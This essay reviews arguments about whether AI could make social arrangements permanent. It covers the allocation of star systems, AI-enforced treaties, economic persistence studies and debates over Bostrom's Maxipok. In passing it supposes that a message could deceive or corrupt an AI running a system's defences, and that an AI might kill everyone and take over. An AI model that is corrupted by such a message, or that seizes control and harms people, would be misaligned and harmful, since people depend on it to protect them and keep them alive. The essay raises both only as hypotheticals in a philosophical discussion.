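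### Dividing the stars

If a state allocated resources by population, it would encourage people to create digital minds before the count. The resources might be very large. Forethought's argument about space starts from defence dominance, meaning that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage could be permanent between stars if it still held once society had invented everything important. An invader would have to bring its equipment across several light years and then slow down, while the defenders had the energy of a whole star. Each star system would then stay with its first owner, or with whomever that owner gave it to.

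The division could come soon after superintelligence. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home.

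If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, most would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. But the first probe to launch wouldn't always arrive first. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would overtake one that left a year earlier at 99% after about 110 light years, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. A rash early launch would therefore decide less than it seems to, but everyone would have a reason to race to build faster probes.

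An auction of stars would favour the richest instead. The seller could share out the proceeds so that people who won none would get some money. But they might spend it within a generation, whereas many stars last for billions of years. Nobody born after the sale could bid, and neither could digital minds without the right to own property.

Governments could also negotiate how to divide the star systems. They might give every country an equal share or reserve some systems for future generations, which neither of the other methods would do by default. But strong countries would bargain hard, and the negotiators might agree on a principle that later generations would find absurd. If they divided the systems in proportion to wealth, as in the imaginary treaty, the result would be much like that of an auction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing a legal framework for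 claims to star systems early. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim territory in space, but any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

It is far from certain that defence will be easier. Defenders may have the advantage against an attacker trying to seize a star system, but not against one trying to wreck it. A projectile doesn't have to slow down, and a single kilogram at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT. If it were fired from ten light years away, light from the launch would reach the target only about 37 days before the projectile did. Defenders could spread out their industry so that no one strike destroyed it, but a new settlement would have little industry to spread. An aggressor might also get what it wanted through threats alone.

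Some owners might also have far more AI systems than others, and someone with a thousand could concentrate their forces on a neighbour with one. An attacker might need to send only a message, if that message could deceive or corrupt the AI running the defences.

If attack were easier than defence, the first allocation of stars might not last, but the eventual result could be even harder to change, because the strongest group might conquer its neighbours until nobody could challenge it. Strong defences would let many owners keep their stars, including unjust owners. An existential catastrophe would still be less likely than under a single bad ruler, because some of the owners would probably use their stars well.

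### Treaties that AI enforces

Two countries sometimes fight because neither can trust the other's promises. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how this can happen when one of them is about to become much stronger.

Suppose countries A and B are dividing resources worth 100. In a war today, A would have a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can therefore expect 60 from a war and B 20. But B has better AI, and in twenty years the odds will be reversed. B offers A a permanent share of 65, which is more than A could expect from fighting now. In twenty years, though, A would expect only 20 from a war, so B could cut A's share to just over 20 without provoking one. Because A expects B to do this, it attacks today.

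If both countries' armies obeyed AI systems that upheld the agreed shares, the promise would be credible. The stronger country would get 65 instead of 60, the weaker one 35 instead of 20, and nobody would have to die. Forethought expects both sides to want some treaties like this, though not necessarily permanent ones.

But a permanent treaty can be hard to avoid. If the treaty expired after twenty years, the declining country would lose its protection just when it began to need it. It would want the treaty to last as long as its rival could exploit its weakness, possibly forever. Two governments that wanted only to prevent a war could therefore bind everyone who came after them. A century later, the second country might have 90% of the people and still only 35% of the resources. Both sides could keep the right to amend the treaty by agreement, which would let them correct mistakes that hurt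 them both, but the country with 65% of the resources would have no reason to accept less.

The same technology could also make threats credible. A country might build an army that would retaliate against any insult, whatever the consequences, hoping that everyone else would give way. If two countries did this at the same time, they could start a war that neither government could stop.

A world government could prevent such wars by controlling every army, but it would have no outside rival to put pressure on it if it governed badly. Forethought imagines governments forming one because small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone. In this scenario, the new government removes the danger but permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and gives the authorities more control over citizens, which makes the future 5% worse at every later time. That loss is far too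 small to count as existential, but it might grow. MacAskill warns that a world that begins by committing to a few minimal moral rules could be drawn step by step into making much more permanent. Later generations could stop partway if the founders had allowed amendments. Otherwise, if the enforcement systems misinterpreted even one rule, people might have to live under that mistake permanently.

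## Would such changes last?

Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, and few societies that came to depend on it have gone back. Farms soon fed more people than hunting and gathering could, so giving them up would have meant starvation. Industrialisation has lasted more than two centuries for much the same reason. Nuclear weapons have lasted about eighty years. South Africa dismantled its own, but nobody can remove the knowledge of how to build them, and the states that still have them are afraid to disarm alone.

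Other changes that looked just as final did not last. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them widely. After the civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking, and guns nearly disappeared from Japanese warfare, although farmers kept some to protect their crops. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon rearmed. Japan's adoption of guns was reversible as long as no enemy threatened the country, and its near-abandonment of them was reversible too.

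Customs can also change after lasting for generations. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates that in parts of eighteenth-century eastern Japan, perhaps a third of all lives ended in infanticide. Local governments began to register pregnancies and pay poor parents to raise their children, and by 1850 a typical couple there was raising four or five children.

Farming, industry and nuclear weapons have lasted because people needed them or feared rivals who had them. Many societies took up farming independently, so it would probably have arisen whatever any one group did. These examples are therefore weak evidence for the most interesting version of the claim about AI, that it could make a change permanent even when things could easily have gone otherwise. The caste system is a better comparison. Genetic evidence shows that many Indian castes have married almost entirely among themselves for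 thousands of years, and neither hunger nor military competition seems to have required it. But caste is an example chosen because it lasted, and customs that died out are much harder to count, so it doesn't show how often such customs last.

### The slave trade and the plough

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events last. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 articles published since 2001 in ten leading economics journals that trace present conditions to historical causes.

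In one of the best-known studies, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trade trust other people less today. They had good reason to suspect this, because during the trade people could get guns, and with them some protection, by selling their neighbours. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

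Nunn and Wantchekon used a 2005 survey in which about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 countries said how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council and others. They compared the answers with estimates of how many slaves traders had shipped from each group between 1400 and 1900, relative to the size of its land. Within each country, people from groups that had lost more people to the slave trade reported less trust, even after adjustment for age, education, occupation and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in slave exports was associated with trust that was lower by 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations.

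Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast to test whether the less trusting groups had sold more slaves in the first place. Groups near the sea lost more people, but sub-Saharan Africans had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so distance should not have affected trust in other ways. This method gave the same kind of result. In Asia and Europe, where this slave trade did not take place, distance from the coast had no significant relation to trust.

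They also looked at people who no longer lived where their ancestors had. If the slave trade had mainly damaged local institutions, trust should depend on where people live now. If it had changed what parents taught their children, trust should depend on ancestry. Both mattered, but ancestry mattered at least twice as much.

Even so, by Nunn and Wantchekon's figures, slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours. The effect may also be temporary. They cite an estimate that 45 years of communism changed East Germans' attitudes to government, and that the difference from West Germans would take 20 to 40 years to disappear after reunification. If effects always faded in that proportion, those of a 400-year slave trade would last roughly 180 to 360 years after it ended. Finding them after a century would then be little evidence that they are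 permanent.

*On the Origin of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) goes back much further, to the use of the plough. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so in societies that used the plough, men tended to do the field work and women worked at home. Alesina and colleagues found that the descendants of plough users hold less equal views about gender and that fewer of the women among them have paid jobs, even though few of these descendants farm today. The pattern also appears among immigrants' children who grew up in the same European country or in the United States, which suggests that families pass the attitudes on.

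### Could the patterns be noise?

Places near one another tend to be alike in many ways, which can make unrelated things seem connected. Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrate the problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a map. They gave each town two numbers, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome", from two random patterns in which neighbouring towns had similar values. The patterns were unrelated, so a sound test should find a significant link only about 5% of the time. A test that ignored the similarity between neighbours found one 38% of the time.

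Data from 250 towns that copy their neighbours may contain only as much information as data from a few dozen independent ones. Large-scale trends are also a problem, because Europe differs from sub-Saharan Africa in hundreds of ways, and any two of those differences will be correlated on a world map.

Conley and Kelly then retested one main result from each of 30 persistence studies. They adjusted for broad geographical patterns and, in most cases, treated each map as only three to five large regions when estimating the result's uncertainty. Most of the original studies had reported p-values of about 0.001 or lower, meaning that if no link existed, the chance of finding one at least as strong would be about 1 in 1,000 or less. After these adjustments, only two of the 30 results were significant at the usual 5% level.

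| Test | p-value, slave trade and mistrust | p-value, plough and women's work |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's method | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Simple geographical trends added | Below 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Flexible trends and large regions | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The plough result was vulnerable from the start because a country's distance from the equator and its region of the world explain 63% of the variation in plough use and 40% of the variation in women's employment, leaving little for the plough itself to explain. The mistrust result held after the simple adjustment and failed only when Conley and Kelly also adjusted separately for three areas around western Nigeria. Nunn and Wantchekon had corrected for similarity between neighbours with a method that Conley himself published in 1999, but the new simulations show that it isn't enough when neighbours are very alike.

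A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is absent. Conley and Kelly stress that they have not disproved any particular study, and that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial: "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." They tested only one regression from each study, and the stricter method can miss real effects because it treats thousands of observations as if they were only a handful.

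Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, applied three simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by over half. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth defended the field in *Persistence* (2020), questioning the validity of such critiques. He accepted that researchers often misattribute effects or search through their data until something looks significant, but concluded that persistence is real and that they should now study when it breaks down. He wrote before the 2024 tests, so his reply can't settle whether those are too strict. The evidence from migrants helps to answer the critics because it separates ancestry from present surroundings. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since people whose ancestors were neighbours will also resemble one another for reasons unconnected with slavery or ploughs.

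Even if all these studies are right, they show only that some events still have modest effects centuries later. They can't show how often that happens, because researchers chose events they suspected had lasting effects. They also concern averages across millions of people, and a slight difference in average trust is very different from a treaty that nobody can amend.

### What could cancel an effect?

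Persistence scepticism is the view that the effects of nearly all events short of extinction fade over long periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines a version of it as an objection to longtermism, the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future.

Sceptics doubt that important differences would last. They can accept that trivial ones might, since a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground may well still be there in a million years. Tarsney points out that an important difference can disappear in two ways. The new state of affairs may end, or it might have come about later anyway. For example, if the richest countries would have bought most of the star systems within a century without the treaty that divided them by wealth, the treaty's effect would be short-lived even if the treaty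 itself lasted forever.

Some institutions may be easy to change now and almost impossible to change later, so changing them at the right moment would make a permanent difference. But people may know too little about how societies work to identify those institutions, and so may be unable to make lasting changes deliberately. Tarsney finds this kind of scepticism more plausible than the view that nothing anyone does could make a lasting difference. An ordinary person who knew the exact chances of every outcome could probably change the far future by writing a single book of instructions, with enough new theorems and correct predictions in it to convince powerful people to follow them.

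To see how much fading matters, Tarsney models "exogenous nullifying events", which are later events that wipe out the difference an action made. Leaving out some detail, the expected benefit of an action is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

summed from a starting point 1,000 years from now until the universe, or the Solar System, can no longer support life. Here *p* is how much the action raises the probability that the world will be in the better state at the starting point. The function *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is per year at time *t*. The rate *r* is the expected number of cancelling events per year, so e^(−*rt*) is the chance that none has happened yet.

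If humanity stays on Earth and the yearly benefit never changes, the formula comes to about *p* × *v*/*r*. An effect lasts 1/*r* years on average, so halving *r* doubles the expected benefit. If humanity spreads to other stars, the yearly benefit grows as people settle more of them. Over some ranges, a tenfold fall in *r* then multiplies the expected benefit by about 10,000, because the effect lasts into a period when the yearly benefit is much larger.

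Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. Under his deliberately pessimistic assumptions, if humanity stays on Earth, reducing extinction risk does more good only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means effects last some 83 million years on average. If humanity settles the stars, the threshold rises to about 0.000135, or an average of 7,400 years. Less pessimistic assumptions about the size of the benefit raise the Earth-bound threshold to about 0.006, or 170 years. There is therefore no single answer in the model to how long an effect must last, and the result depends strongly on *r*, which nobody knows. Tarsney thinks *r* is probably below 0.01 a year and can't rule out values so small that nothing would be cancelled before the last stars burn out.

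### From a thousand years to a million

If an effect has a constant yearly cancellation rate *r*, it survives *T* years with probability e^(−*rT*). The same formula can describe a law, a border or a moral belief.

| Chance of cancellation each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically never | Practically never |
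| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

It is hard to tell from history which of the lower rows is right. The US Constitution is over 200 years old, but an institution with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending each year would have about a 78% chance of lasting 250 years. Even very old customs are consistent with a fairly high yearly chance of ending. If a thousand customs each faced that 1-in-1,000 chance, about 50 would still exist after 3,000 years, so the survival of caste is roughly what a sceptic should expect. Almost none of the thousand would last 10,000 years.

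Someone unsure of the rate should not simply use a middle figure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is one in a thousand and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The effect then has about a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years and nearly a 4% chance of lasting a million. Almost all of both probabilities comes from the possibility that the rate is one in a million. So one can agree with the sceptics about every past institution and still give some weight to extreme persistence, provided there is a real chance that something new will lower the rate.

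AI is the main candidate for lowering *r*, through methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose, such as error correction, checks for drift and the suppression of rivals. But the risks from separate threats add up. If ten independent threats each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending an arrangement in a given year, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Removing nine of them would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, and the arrangement would still have practically no chance of lasting a million years. For an arrangement to last that long, AI would have to remove nearly every threat, including the hardest one to remove.

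### Competition and cultural change

Competition between societies may be the hardest source of change to remove. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He still thinks technology could remove many other sources of change, but he sees no particular reason it would stop one society from attacking another, or from using the threat of attack to get its way.

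The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. As Karnofsky describes it, competition would continue among digital people, whose numbers would grow until they had to work almost constantly to survive. An arrangement that made its supporters less productive would then be outcompeted, even if they had carefully protected it from errors. Hanson has also argued that cultures' deepest norms drift in ways that nobody chose and that may not help those cultures survive. A dominant culture whose members have few children may eventually be replaced by smaller groups that have many. On this view, a society that shut out rivals would keep changing but would lose the competitive pressure that weeds out bad changes.

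Karnofsky accepts that military competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead, the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space were easy to defend. But these scenarios depend on contested assumptions about how fast one power could pull ahead, whether rivals would trust each other, and whether weapons would favor defenders.

Whether competition also wears away values is a separate issue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that the world's values might become stable without much deliberate effort under four conditions: society has finished inventing important technologies, people no longer die of old age, anyone can easily give AI systems any goal and keep that goal in place, and AI systems are equally good at gathering resources and defending themselves whatever their final goals are. The fourth condition is the most direct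 answer to Hanson.

Suppose one owner of star systems wants to fill hers with art, while her neighbour only wants more star systems. If her AI can postpone the art and build defences as well as his can, competition gives his values no advantage. But if she starts on the art at once, she will have fewer resources left for defence. She might lose everything if attack is easy, but nothing if a small garrison can hold a star. The effect of competition on values therefore depends largely on how many resources an owner needs to stay safe while pursuing something else.

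Competition could also make the far future predictable. If it always favours the most productive and aggressive beings, they will probably end up with most of the galaxy, whoever is in charge today. Karnofsky distinguishes this outcome both from deliberate lock-in and from "true dynamism", in which the future stays open, perhaps because people have taken steps to keep it so. He argues that if this century determines which of the three happens, it is still extraordinarily important, but that follows only if people can affect which one they get. If the competitive outcome would happen whatever anyone did, it would last as farming has, without anyone's choice having caused it.

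Karnofsky is "far from confident" about his reasoning on lock-in, but he doesn't think his wider case depends on it. Even if nothing were permanent, this could be people's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted across society. Progress in the laboratory can be fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change their habits, training and rules, and because people are cautious wherever mistakes could kill.

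Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. They had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers, and the benefits took around forty years to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, and they expect much of people's work to become supervising and controlling AI systems. They are sceptical of the idea of superintelligence, partly because they think many real tasks leave little room to outperform capable people with good tools.

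If they are right, several routes to permanent change become less likely. Rivals could catch up with whichever country was ahead, governments could correct one mistake before making the next, and a would-be dictator could not quickly replace an army of people with AI systems.

But slow change can also be hard to reverse. Electricity spread slowly, yet people now depend on it, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require rapid progress. A normal technology could therefore leave people just as dependent as a revolutionary one, though they would have more chances to notice it happening. The view that AI is a normal technology is a strong objection to predictions of sudden lock-in, but a much weaker one to predictions that people will lose skills and influence.

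AI has spread very unevenly so far. Anthropic's programmers rely on it heavily, while some school districts ban it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect fast adoption to come first in software, where people can easily test the results. It would be stronger evidence against their view if courts, hospitals and armies handed their decisions to AI just as quickly. They also assume that people and institutions control how fast AI is adopted. If AI systems could redesign an organisation and then run it, the need to retrain staff would no longer slow adoption, and comparisons with electricity would be less useful.

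### Past change and future change

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts that civilisation has always been changing but argues that it need not continue to. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable while the wheel spins but the ball always ends up in one slot.

Comparing history to a roulette ball shows that a long record of change doesn't rule out stability later, but it doesn't show that stability is coming. The ball stops because friction uses up its energy and nothing replaces it. MacAskill thinks historical change comes largely from things that could run out, including competition between states. If Hanson is right, competition will keep driving change.

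MacAskill also questions the other half of the sceptics' position, that extinction is the one event whose effects are sure to last. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation, since the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Together, these figures imply a chance of about a quarter or less that this part of the universe would stay empty. In Tarsney's terms, a replacement civilisation would cancel part of the effect of human extinction.

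This makes extinction less special, but it would still be far more lasting than past social changes. A 50% chance of a new intelligent species over 500 million years corresponds to a cancellation rate of about 1.4 in a billion a year, and no social arrangement in history has had a rate nearly that low. Even if another intelligent species evolved, humans would still be gone for good. MacAskill's point helps his case only if AI could make some arrangements comparably durable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could, and that the main limits would be aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy and perhaps some physical event that disrupted the whole universe. Aliens could therefore cut short the effects of an AI-enforced constitution, just as they could take humanity's place after extinction.

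MacAskill also argues that scepticism about predicting the long run is hard to apply consistently. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Someone who thinks nobody can predict which civilisations will turn out better therefore has no basis for saying that such a takeover would be bad in the long run. Most people think it would be bad, so they already accept that some predictions of this kind are reasonable. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction and refuse to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China. A sceptic could answer that the second comparison is harder, because two human societies are much more alike than either is to an AI civilisation. MacAskill responds that human-led futures probably also differ dramatically in value. If so, the sceptic has to explain why nobody could foresee any of that difference,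 which is a separate question from whether it would last.

He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which indicates how much he thinks could soon become settled. If the future will be either very good or worthless, and the chances are now even, a fall of a third would be like learning enough by 2100 to move the odds to about 79 to 21, one way or the other, with much still undecided. The estimate is a judgement, and a persistence sceptic who expected the effects of nearly everything except extinction to fade would give a much lower figure. No historical record is long enough to show which of them is right.

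## How much should these changes count beside existential risk?

If AI could make some social changes permanent, anyone trying to improve the long run would have to decide how to divide their effort between influencing those changes and preventing existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An outcome with a permanently unfair treaty about the stars would still be "OK" as long as most of the future's value survived.

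Bostrom's argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out a version that Bostrom calls conservative. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which leaves room for 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives on average, far more than a charity could save through almost any work for people alive today.

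Beckstead objects, though, that the size of the future doesn't by itself favour work on existential risk over other lasting improvements. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, making all of them better by one part in a hundred million is as valuable as lowering the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. Extinction is a much bigger problem than a slightly worse future, but that alone is a weak reason to work on it. People also need to know how much effort others already put into each problem and how much difference more effort would make.

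### Two parts of an action's impact

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi use a formula to separate the two ways an action can improve the long run:

Δ*EV* = (*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

Here *x* is the action and *b* is a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. Δ*EV* is how much the action raises the expected value of the future compared with the baseline. *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities of avoiding an existential catastrophe under the action and the baseline, respectively. *Kx* and *Kb* are the corresponding expected values of the future if no existential catastrophe happens. A future after an existential catastrophe counts as zero.

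The first product is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the existential impact.

### When is a world government worth its price?

MacAskill and Assadi apply this distinction to their world government, which ends the threat of bioterrorism but makes the future 5% worse through lasting authoritarian control. It lowers the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. If a future without either extinction or a world government is worth 1, then *Pb* is 0.99, *Px* is 1, *Kb* is 1 and *Kx* is 0.95. The existential impact is

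(1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01,

and the trajectory impact is

1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The total is −0.04, so the world government makes the future worse in expectation. Maxipok nevertheless favours it, because it lowers existential risk.

Other numbers give other answers.

| Extinction risk without and with the government | Loss of value if humanity survives | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
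|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0% | 5% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1% and 0% | 0.5% | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 5% and 0% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 10% and 0% | 5% | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 50% and 45% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.0275 | +0.0225 |

If the government removes the risk completely, it is worth having whenever the risk is greater than the loss. In the last row, a five-point fall in risk outweighs a 5% loss, because the loss matters only if humanity survives, which is far from certain.

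The case for refusing the government also depends on how long the loss lasts. If authoritarian control affected only a tenth of the future's value, it would reduce the total by 0.5%, and the government would be worth having. The break-even point in the original case is a fifth, so in a future of a million equally good years, the control would have to last more than 200,000 years before refusing the government was the better choice.

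### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be good advice if such cases almost never arose. They would be rare under a premise MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either very good or nearly worthless, whatever anyone does. People could then improve the future only by making a very good one more likely.

Even if futures fall into two separate groups, that isn't enough to show that reducing existential risk should take priority over these changes. Suppose every good future is worth between 95 and 100 and every other future is worth nothing. A world government that moved humanity from 100 to 95 would still lose more value than a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would gain. For existential risk to take priority, the good futures would have to be so similar that the differences between them mattered less than any cut in risk people could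 realistically achieve. MacAskill and Assadi grant an assumption of this kind and ask whether there are good reasons to expect the two groups at all.

### Would surviving civilisations converge?

The first defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations tend to approach the best course. In the version that MacAskill and Assadi examine, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90% of it. On this view, those who inherited shares under the star-system treaty would sooner or later see that the shares were unjust and correct them.

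MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is right and not care, or refuse to hear moral arguments because he expected them to change his mind. People in freer societies could also fail to work out what is good, or be unable to act on it because of earlier commitments.

An economic argument for convergence is that selfish wants run out. Someone who owns a thousand star systems can do little more for herself with another one, so even a slight wish to do good would decide how she used nearly all her wealth. But some selfish wants have no limit. She might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for the sake of owning them. Two rivals who each want to be the richest person alive will always want more. Unselfish owners could also be mistaken, and fill their star systems with temples to their god.

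One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument, thinks unselfish people might still come to agree. If they all want to do what is right but are unsure what that is, pooling their evidence should bring their opinions closer. This won't work if one simply wants to help chickens and another cows, since no evidence could settle their disagreement. Agreement therefore requires most people in power to care about being right and to keep listening to each other.

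### Does value have an upper limit?

The second defence of Dichotomy is that a near-best future may be easy to achieve. A possible example is a world with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, and no war or environmental destruction. Few people would trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has an upper limit, this future may be close to it, and so may many others.

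MacAskill and Assadi point out that the limit on value would have to lie in a narrow range. If it were too high, ordinary good futures would fall far short of it, and if it were too low, today's world would almost have reached it and the far future would hardly matter. The value of an action would also depend strangely on distant events. If alien civilisations already contained most of the value there could be, humanity could add only a little more. Over such a small range, value would rise almost in a straight line despite the limit, so a 5% cut in the number of happy people would lose about 5% of what humanity could add.

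There may be no limit to how bad the future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. A world of extreme suffering seems ten times worse if it is ten times larger, so bad futures wouldn't all have a value close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi add that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If the happy future above were near the upper limit, the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as that one is good. Even a minuscule chance of it would then make the expected value of humanity's survival negative, which wouldn't support Maxipok. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that huge numbers of people would go on living lives worse than death if they could end them, though he makes an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat.

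Views that set no upper limit on value also have problems. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, MacAskill says it seems wrong to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble has twice the expected value if value grows in proportion to size. He has no overall view he is happy with.

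### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be a kind of computer that runs extremely happy minds with as few resources as possible. If valorium is over a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, even a pleasant civilisation that makes something else has a future worth almost nothing compared with the superb future of one that makes valorium.

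Valorium should be compared with the things future people are likely to choose. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show valorium must be far better than those things, because people can make rare arrangements on purpose. General Motors makes cars, for example, even though nearly all arrangements of matter fail to make a working car.

The evidence on how much better experiences could get is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness tend to grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light's strength adds about the same perceived brightness. Most people would probably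 also prefer ten years as good as their best experiences so far to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If so, they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times as good as their best so far.

None of this shows what other minds could feel. Evolution may have made intense pain easier to produce than intense joy because an animal can lose all its future descendants by dying in a minute, but can't gain nearly as many in that time. Engineers designing a new kind of mind wouldn't face this constraint. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best uses are so much better.

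### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups could use their resources differently. If groups that make valorium own 30% of the star systems, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one, and raising their share to 31% raises its value to about 31%. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that slightly increasing the influence of people with better values before settlement begins could improve the future. That change would be too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

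A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that a division among very many groups would support Dichotomy. Good and bad choices would average out, so nearly all futures in which humanity survived until the division would be about equally valuable. This is true if the groups choose independently. With a million equal groups, each with a 30% chance of making valorium, the share that make it will almost certainly be between 29.8% and 30.2%. But the groups might all rely on similar AI advisers or share the same founding laws. Anyone who influenced those advisers or laws could change the 30% chance for all the groups, and averaging would not cancel the effect.

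MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows enough to be confident of Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely. If it is true, the future is worth either 0 or 100, and if it is false, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She should give a 40% chance to a future worth between 10 and 90. In the world-government case, if she thinks the 5% loss would disappear under Dichotomy, she still expects a 2.5% loss, which outweighs the 1% gain. She would have to be more than 80% sure of Dichotomy to support the government.

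This calculation assumes that the same amount is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If valorium would make the future a thousand times more valuable, perhaps people should act as if it exists even if they doubt it. MacAskill and Assadi object that this reasoning has no stopping point. A view on which valorium is a hundred times better still would matter even more, unless it were at least a hundred times less likely, and there is always a more extreme view. They are right that this is suspicious, although there is no agreed method for comparing stakes across moral theories. The argument from divided resources is more convincing because it avoids this problem.

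### Is Maxipok only a rule of thumb?

Bostrom's email to Beckstead also contains a more practical defence. He said that anyone can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best", a principle of "perfect sterility". He accepted that the world's values and ability to cooperate might vary by degrees and affect the long-run outcome by degrees. He suggested aiming for a civilisation that people could trust to settle moral uncertainty well and find fair compromises where it couldn't. He pointed out that Maxipok doesn't require direct methods such as asteroid defence, so someone who follows it can work on better institutions if that reduces existential risk most.

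In 2026, Cotton-Barratt made a similar point against MacAskill and Assadi in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He objects that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be false. It can only give good advice more or less often than other rules. MacAskill and Assadi test the more precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted so strong a claim even when he broadly believed in Maxipok.

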